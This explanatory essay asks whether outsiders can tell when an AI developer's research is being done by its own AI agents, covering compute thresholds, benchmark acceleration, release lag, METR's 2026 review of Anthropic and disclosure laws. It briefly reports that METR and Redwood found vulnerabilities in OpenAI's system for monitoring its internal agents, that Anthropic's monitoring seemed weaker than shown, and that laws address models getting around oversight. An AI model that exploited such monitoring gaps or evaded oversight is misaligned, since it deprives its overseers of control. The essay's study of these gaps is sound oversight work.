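In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same point on social media and put many of the models well below that figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The totals include the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) noted on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

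Nesov then revised the Opus estimate. If Anthropic had used a quarter of the compute, the chips were probably doing more precise and therefore slower arithmetic than Nesov had assumed and serving customers less efficiently, and the model had probably been trained on less text for its size. Only Anthropic knows whether these assumptions are right. Kaplan's "most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did exceed 10^26.

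Several rules use training compute to decide which models need oversight. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called it the most suitable metric then available for this purpose. It correlates with capability and risk, and developers can measure it early. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the American AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 to identify "controlled models". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

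A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even though some were among the strongest in the world. A threshold of 10^25 would probably have caught many of them, but outsiders can't count them without exact figures. The difference also matters in American politics. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in late November 2026 that a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Most Claude models that year were within a factor of ten of it.

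A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. If automated research raised that rate to ninefold a year, the same drop would take just over one year. A developer that sped up its research on the same chips could therefore train equally capable models below the threshold sooner, and the rule would cover fewer of its models just as oversight became more urgent.

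A larger problem for detecting automated research is that thresholds count the operations used for each model separately. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If training runs reach 40% of that, a site with 100,000 H100s, the size of the largest in mid-2024, would need about 15 days to perform 10^26 operations. xAI's Colossus 2, for which Epoch AI forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, would need about one day, so it could perform some 350 such runs a year. At that scale, one training run is a tiny part of what a developer's chips do. Most automated research happens in experiments and in the agents' own inference, and a developer could greatly increase both without any single model crossing the threshold.

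backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements. Some plans for slowing AI development would let everyone share algorithms and rely on governments to monitor the large clusters that can exploit them. If 10^26 operations or fewer are enough for a frontier model, smaller and unmonitored clusters may also be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. On Nesov's guesses, the Fable 5.0 model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. That is a smaller safety margin than the plans assumed, but a developer would still need a cluster of considerable size.

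### Hiring and publications

Job advertisements, staff numbers and research papers are all public to some degree but hard to interpret. A developer whose agents run the experiments might hire fewer junior engineers, or it might hire more people because each could direct more work. Ordinary coding assistants also affect hiring. A drop in published papers could mean that machines now make the discoveries, or that the company now keeps them from its rivals. Staff numbers helped Epoch AI's researchers estimate OpenAI's research inputs, but only on the assumption that people were doing the research.

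### Scores of released models

A released model is more informative because it is a product of the research. Anyone can test it, and researchers combine the results into indexes such as Epoch AI's ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to put models that took different tests on one scale. It uses a statistical method from educational testing. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to mathematics questions, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

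p = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty matches its ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a true interval scale, on which an extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as an extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. So even if these scores start rising twice as fast, AI may not be improving twice as fast.

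Outsiders have already detected one acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a separate trend and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress stayed linear on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit code and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted because a computer can check the answers.

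In this episode, public data showed a real change within about two years, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect automated research from scores. But the apparent cause was a new training method devised by people, and the same bend would have appeared in the chart if AI systems had directed the research.

### Two developers with the same site

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have identical data centres and chips, sell similar chatbots and each run thousands of experiments a month. Alder's researchers choose, launch and interpret the experiments, while at Birch AI agents do all of this and a few people read their summaries. Birch uses some of its chips to run the agents, but both data centres are busy around the clock.

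The table sets out what an outsider could expect to differ.

| Sign | Who can see it | Expected difference at Birch | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Anyone with satellite images | None | – |
| Power draw | The utility | Little or none | Changes in customer demand |
| Chip purchases | Chip makers, partly investors | None at first, perhaps larger orders later | Growing sales, new investment |
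| Cloud contracts | The provider and the developer | None | – |
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders estimate it | Perhaps less for the same ability | Better methods that people found |
| Hiring | Anyone, in part | Perhaps fewer junior engineers | Cost cutting, coding assistants |
| Papers | Anyone | Unclear | Commercial secrecy |
| Customers' usage limits and prices | Customers | Perhaps tighter limits | Demand outgrowing supply |
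| Pace of releases | Anyone | Perhaps faster | Competition, smaller steps |
| Benchmark scores | Anyone, after release | Perhaps sudden jumps | A bigger training run, a new method |
| Records of who launched each experiment | The developer | Completely different | – |

Outsiders can best measure the physical signs at the top, and these hardly differ between Alder and Birch. The signs that might differ depend on how fast Birch's research is going and what Birch chooses to sell. If Birch's agents were only as good as Alder's researchers, even these signs would be the same.

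### How much a weak sign can teach

Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a sign as evidence is the chance of seeing it at a Birch divided by the chance of seeing it at an Alder. Multiplying the initial odds that a developer is like Birch by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain developer is a Birch, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The observer then learns that the developer is putting up another building. If 90% of Birches and 85% of Alders would be building, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to 0.265, so the probability rises by only one percentage point, to 21%, even if the observer paid for excellent satellite images and counted every fan.

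New buildings, more cooling, a bigger grid connection and larger chip orders all follow from one decision to expand, so ten such signs together provide little more evidence than the first. If they were independent, ten of them would bring the probability to 31%.

Suppose the developer tightens its customers' usage limits, which 40% of Birches but only 20% of Alders would do in a given period. The ratio is 2, so the probability rises from 20% to 33%. If the limits stay the same, it falls to about 16%. The company's records of who launched its experiments would be far more informative. If 95% of Birches and 5% of Alders had records in which agents launched most of the experiments, finding such records would raise the probability from 20% to 83%. These percentages are invented, and anyone who thinks the physical signs differ more between Birches and Alders can use other numbers. But to learn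 much, the observer needs a sign that is several times more likely in one case than in the other.

### Signs that probably would differ

The second premise is too strong if it means that nothing would change. If research went several times faster, a company should eventually produce better models sooner, and it would have reasons to give that research more computing power.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert some from serving customers, who might notice lower usage limits, higher prices or slower answers.

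High demand can also leave customers short of chips. The newsletter digest in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that chip rental prices, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in the four months to spring 2026. Todd expects a rise like this if AI workers become valuable enough to bid for chips, but the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools would also explain it.

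Sudden jumps in public scores have the same weakness. Claude Mythos Preview is an example. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, scored about 153 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. Gains of that size had previously taken around six months, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post that read the scores off Anthropic's chart. Splitting the trend at Opus 4.6 gives a growth rate of 15.7 points a year before the split and 67.4 after it.

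Todd considered four explanations. The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period. Anthropic might have used an unusually large training run, which the model's roughly fivefold price suggests. Models might be acquiring general skills that make further progress on long tasks easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of their work. Todd found the first two the most plausible. Anthropic itself attributed the bend to human research, according to hugobowne's summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The next release, Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend, as a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out. Opus is the smaller line of models, so this doesn't prove that research had returned to its old pace, but it does show that an observer can conclude little from one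 jump.

Several signs together would be more convincing than one. If faster releases, withdrawn chips and a jump in scores were each twice as likely at a Birch as at an Alder, and independent of one another, seeing all three would raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the developer is a Birch from 20% to 67%. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because one very large training run at an Alder could both take chips from customers and produce the jump in scores. An observer who saw the signs persist over several generations of models would have better grounds for suspicion.

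The strongest public sign of automated AI research so far is a statement in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic defines this as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where automation is a plausible cause of the increase. However, this information came from inside the company, and a developer that stays private doesn't have to file such a prospectus.

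### Release lag

Even a good sign visible to outsiders arrives late, because developers use their models internally before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The announcement came on 7 April 2026, so staff had the model by 24 February at the latest, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6.

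As with GPT-4's six-month lag, the hidden progress is the lag multiplied by the ratio of the current speed of research to its earlier speed. If research runs at twice its earlier speed, a six-week lag hides about three months of progress at the old pace. At four times the speed, it hides nearly six months.

The gap between a company's internal models and its public ones is smallest on the day of an announcement. If releases come every two months, the newest public model has been in use inside the company for three and a half months just before the next release. If progress is twice as fast as before, that equals seven months of progress at the old pace.

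Lag also delays any statistical test. Suppose a developer's pace doubles on 1 January, and it finishes a new model every two months and announces each one six weeks later. An analyst who wants three new scores before concluding that the trend has changed will have to wait until mid-August. By then the company will have made as much progress as it would have made in 15 months at the old pace. Relying on one score would be quicker, but a single score is easy to misread, as Mythos Preview showed.

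The delay before release may be longer than six weeks. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, all still unreleased in early December, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心. The August model had therefore gone unreleased for at least three months. Outsiders know about these models only because Anthropic chose to publish the charts. Similarly, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, could report that one of OpenAI's measures of training progress had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 because OpenAI had just released the data.

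### Giving outsiders early access

The most direct remedy is to let outsiders use internal models sooner. Patel has urged Anthropic and OpenAI to release theirs. A more formal proposal, called internal model transparency, would require a company that deploys a model internally to give researchers at other laboratories access to it.

The main purpose of letting rivals use a company's AI researcher is to weaken the race towards automated research. A company that builds the best AI researcher can normally use it to improve everything else it makes, so its rivals have to follow or lose. If they could use it too, the company would gain much less from having built it first. Each company would then have more reason to let others pay for the research tools and to compete on something else, such as better data.

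A proposal to make developers offer models to others as soon as their own staff start using them would also make those models more visible to outsiders. Rival laboratories would learn how good a model was on about the same day as its developer's staff. If the proposal included trusted evaluators such as METR, people without a commercial interest could also look for dangerous behaviour. Supporters point to a 2026 hacking incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an OpenAI model used only for research. Outside testers with access might have found the problem earlier. Supporters also argue that a regulator would have little to inspect, since it would only need to confirm that the developer was offering the model to others.

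If developers had to give rivals early access to their models, a developer could serve a weakened copy, and an outsider would struggle to prove it without access to the original. It could also charge so much that no rival used the service. Someone would have to decide which companies belong to the scheme. Early access would also help lagging companies catch up, which would speed up progress across the industry in the short run and leave more companies to bring into any later agreement to slow down. If only American companies took part, Chinese developers could go on automating their research without the same obligation.

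Giving a model to several rival companies in its first week would also create a safety risk. Its filters against dangerous requests and its arrangements for secure hosting would be unfinished, so theft or misuse would be more likely than if the model had stayed in one building. Restricting access to a few evaluators would reduce this risk, but it would also remove the proposal's intended effect on competition.

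In the thought experiment, even if Birch complied in full, outsiders would learn how capable its model was but not how many of Birch's experiments the model had chosen and launched. A rule would also have to define internal deployment, because Birch might give its strongest model only to a team of twenty people, or only to other agents. If the duty began when most staff could use a model, which is the point marked by the dates on Anthropic's own chart, the most automated research would be the easiest to leave out.

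## What METR found inside Anthropic in 2026 and what the public was shown

The records that would distinguish Alder from Birch are inside the company, so the argument now depends on its third premise, that developers don't volunteer such evidence in a form that others can check. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which in the summer of 2026 invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic volunteered a great deal to this one outside group, and the dispute since then has been about how much of it anyone else can check.

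### Eleven weeks of access

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own, more technical list of what it saw. The list includes measures of pretraining, the first phase of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and of reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards the model for completing tasks. It also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

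METR called this access unprecedented, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its limits. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models itself, so the models' scores are Anthropic's own measurements. The scores seem unlikely to be invented, because false ones would have had to agree with the training records and with what about 15 employees told METR.

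Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway through. The check concerned how the company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

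The timing also drew attention. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the Associated Press reported (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 12 September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly.

### From a benchmark index to an acceleration factor

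METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The method is roughly to plot each Anthropic model's score against its date, fit one line to the scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to those since, and divide the second slope by the first, which gives 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of LessWrong comments that redraws METR's graph in several ways, uses a recent slope of 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year, and at that pace the past year's progress would have taken about 23 months.

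The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a year of recent progress equals between 18 and 34 months at the earlier pace. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include in the fit or how to turn benchmark results into a score.

The second of these matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer's score on a test rises from 50% to 55% in one year and, a few years later, from 90% to 95% in another. If the test has equally many questions at every level of difficulty, and a model solves everything below its own level, the two gains represent the same increase in ability, so progress has not sped up. If instead all the questions are equally hard, and the formula from the Epoch method, with the parameter a set to 1, gives the chance of answering one correctly, the first gain takes 0.20 units of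 ability and the second takes 0.75. The same test results then give an acceleration factor of 3.7.

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumed difficulty was distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The problem is getting worse because models increasingly score near the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, where the assumption about the remaining questions has the most influence.

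METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. With this kind of method, adding a model changes the estimated difficulty of the questions, which can change the other models' scores. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The first explanation would mean that the true factor is below 1.9, and the second would mean that 1.4 is misleading. Bot Mutiny reports both and doesn't indicate that METR could choose between them.

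METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the earlier period, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. The judgment drew on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic did not let METR publish. It applies only to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how far it carries over to messier work.

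nostalgebraist (2024) accepts the number but disputes what it means, in a comment added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment came out. The comment splits the public index by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed a very similar change, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. If each company sped up once, at different times, the simplest explanation may be that Anthropic was late in applying reinforcement learning at large scale.

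This is a strong point, particularly because OpenAI's faster pace then continued in a roughly straight line. A new training method can evidently speed up progress for a long time, so the fact that Anthropic's faster pace lasted a year does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. METR partly agrees, as it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about why the pace was still high in October 2026.

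### What the unreleased models added

An observer who saw only the released models could explain the scores as a one-time jump with Mythos Preview in April 2026, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz had always doubted this explanation but considers it a valid reading of the public data. At the old rate of 15 points a year, scores would rise by seven or eight points in the six months after Mythos Preview, compared with about fourteen if progress had sped up to 29 points a year.

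The scores of Anthropic's internal models are evidence against the single step. Including them raises the estimated factor from about 1.7, the figure in the document Anthropic published with a recent Haiku model, to about 1.9. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. More importantly, the scores allowed METR to say that the trend itself had probably changed, without waiting for Anthropic to release the models.

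METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, as Anthropic's chart does. If a small team has each model for the same length of time before then, using the earlier dates would shift every point equally and leave the slope unchanged. If that period has been getting longer, the later points on the graph are too far to the right and the true slope is steeper. No public information shows which is the case.

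Two of the unreleased models on METR's graph have the same dates as released models and score within 1.7 points of them, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, these two unreleased scores add little information about the trend beyond the released ones.

dprkay also tried combining the two explanations. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data quite well, and allowing ten weeks for researchers to make use of the new model raises the figure to 1.69. METR's analysis therefore counts against a jump with no change in slope, but it is weaker against a jump plus a smaller change. On dprkay's preferred account, Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The models below Mythos confuse things further. Without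 Mythos and the smaller Sonnet line, the scores since late 2025 climb by almost 35 points a year, which can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that they have been catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs.

Even so, the inside evidence changed the minds of well-informed people. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks both should have expected it, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that their research was accelerating. But such statements are hard to weigh without data, and it seems reasonable that careful outsiders discounted them.

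### How much of the speed-up to credit to AI

METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, everything else that changed would have brought it to only 1.2 times that pace. METR reached the figure by judgment, and readers can't retrace it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons.

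The public did see some of the supporting evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. This is what one would expect if labour had been holding research back.

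Other interviewees pointed to factors besides AI. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it probably the biggest factor. Anthropic blacked out a third researcher's favoured explanation, so readers can tell only that it was something other than AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

METR also saw informal Slack polls from October, in which staff voted with emoji. On average, respondents said the best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold, which METR regarded as very loose evidence. A better estimate is hard to make from outside. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred that researchers' output had more than doubled, but had to assume that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

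Cotra works backwards from the doubling to ask whether a figure like 12 is believable. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so if capabilities as a whole improved twice as fast, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast. Cotra puts this at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Redwood's division of progress, two thirds from algorithms and one third from training runs, gives the lower end, since

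2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2

If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in research, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra takes the algorithmic speed-up as 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty, and gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find after several months of faster progress, so Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

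The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker than it seems, because the calculated answer depends heavily on the weight assumed for labour. For algorithms to progress 2.5 times as fast, labour must be about 5 times as productive if its weight is 0.55, Redwood's central value, and about 16 times as productive if its weight is one third. A poll answer anywhere between 5 and 16 would have seemed to confirm the calculation.

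The same numbers bear on the debate about experiment compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without extra growth in compute rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments must limit research. The arithmetic supports this, because with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research input, and algorithms would need to improve faster than that. Davidson adds that shortages may still appear later, and that methods which work only at large scale could limit progress once training runs stop growing. Davidson also acknowledges that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to conclude that progress had become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, and so should expect more from each additional unit of research.

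METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to. The acceleration METR measured therefore came from AI assisting researchers or working under supervision.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic published its own estimates, and comparing them with the private ones shows most clearly what the public missed. The company issues risk reports on how much danger it thinks its models pose, and METR reviewed parts of them three times in 2026.

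METR's first review, in May, covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it, a situation METR studied that summer.

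Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with it. METR was persuaded by evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Such evidence exists only for models that people outside the company can use.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that better evidence existed even then. Anthropic had given METR a private supplement containing an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research. METR published its original review alongside the updated one and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. METR's review had some effect on what the public could read, though it came three months after the report.

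In October METR reviewed Anthropic's case that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

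The November review again covered automated research, this time in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly under two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it. Even so, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that describing this as roughly two would have informed readers better than describing it as less than two.

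The public wording was true of 1.97, but it would have been equally true of 1.2. The difference matters because two is the threshold in Anthropic's policy for dramatically accelerated progress, and 1.97 put the company just below it and possibly above it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

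A careful reader could have worked out part of this from public sources. In late September, Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Opus 5.5. If both statements describe the same quantity, the factor was between 1.5 and 2, a range that includes the private estimate. But public sources did not reveal the company's own view that it might already have crossed the threshold.

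Anthropic later told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra, after reading METR's assessment and the policy, thinks it already has. But METR's baseline may differ from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it warned may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, which could give a smaller factor. Readers would need the underlying data to work out how much smaller.

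### The redactions

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important items in a table so that readers could see at least what kind of evidence was missing. The comparison below draws on that table and on the accounts of Cotra, Lorica and Mowshowitz.

| Question | What the public can read | What Anthropic withheld |
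|---|---|---|
| How fast are benchmark scores rising? | About 1.9 times the earlier rate, with scores for internal models | – |
| How fast are algorithms improving? | No figure | The estimates |
| Why credit AI with most of the speed-up? | A judgment of about 80%, with some interviews and polls | METR's main reasons |
| What could slow progress down? | METR saw no clear obstacle over the next year | The details of possible bottlenecks |
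| How good will the next models be? | No forecast | Anthropic's forecasts |

Anthropic's stated aim for the redactions, which METR quotes, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions on social media. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to pin down. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

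This is a serious reason, but it applies better to some of the missing material than to the rest. A description of a particular bottleneck could help a rival decide where to put its researchers. An estimate of how fast algorithms are improving reveals less, although a rival could learn from it that some line of work is succeeding. METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. In early December Anthropic published charts with the scores of three unreleased models, so its view of what is too sensitive is not fixed. Outsiders cannot tell whether anything in those charts overlaps with what it kept from METR's readers in November.

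METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and complained that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts redactions in exchange for it, but suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then read the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

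Mowshowitz also suspects that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one, because METR implied that the index was only the part it could show. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. The redacted material may consist of suggestive measurements that knowledgeable people still disagree about. If so, publishing it in full would let more people join the debate but wouldn't settle it.

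### Whether METR is independent enough

If the public must trust METR, its funding and its ties to the companies it studies matter. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and tokens from those companies. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For the Anthropic assessment, it received free tokens and used them mostly to analyse data. METR disclosed that one member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

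The need for access probably puts more pressure on METR than tokens or job offers do. METR could do this work only because Anthropic gave it access, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise the redactions could affect its access to companies in future. An evaluator in that position has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers can't see what it chose not to say.

METR's record in 2026 gives some reassurance about its independence. It found Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, caught a counting error, doubted the company's monitoring, and said that models Anthropic had described as below its threshold might have been above it. METR published these findings while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which an evaluator beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. The findings don't rule out softer treatment elsewhere.

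The public has seen less of what goes on inside other companies. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it as it stood on 21 July 2026 and earlier. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The exercise tested whether the company would notice an agent misbehaving. It did not measure how fast OpenAI's research was going or how much of it the agents were doing, so it gives outsiders no OpenAI figure to compare with Anthropic's 1.9.

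## What the law requires developers to report about internal use

METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic decided which evidence METR's readers would see. The argument's fourth premise is that no law compels developers to give outsiders this kind of information. Since Apollo Research described the problem in April 2025, California and New York have passed laws that explicitly cover internal use. But these laws require reports about danger, and a developer can comply without disclosing how much of its research its models do or how fast that research is going.

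### Four sets of rules

The table below sets out the rules for a model that its developer uses but does not sell. The California column follows the text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York and European Union columns rely mainly on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper's analysis of the rules as they stood in January 2026. The federal column follows *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

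| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice | US: voluntary framework of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use? | Yes, by name | Yes, by name | Disputed if the model is never sold | No |
| Trigger | Internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, by a company with revenue above $500 million | Much as in California, if the model has a link to New York | Placing a model on the market, or perhaps putting it into service for the company's own use | A planned release |
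| What the developer provides | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A general safety framework, incident reports, and a detailed report if the model counts as marketed | Access to the model |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | Federal government |
| Timing | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months | When risks change materially, and after serious incidents | Up to 30 days before release |
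| Public? | Only the developer's general framework | Only the developer's general framework | Mostly not | No |

### California's confidential summaries

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Companies covered by the law must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight.

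A company must follow the framework it writes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework includes a threshold for accelerated research, as Anthropic's does, the company would break the law if it crossed that threshold and didn't take the steps the framework requires. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

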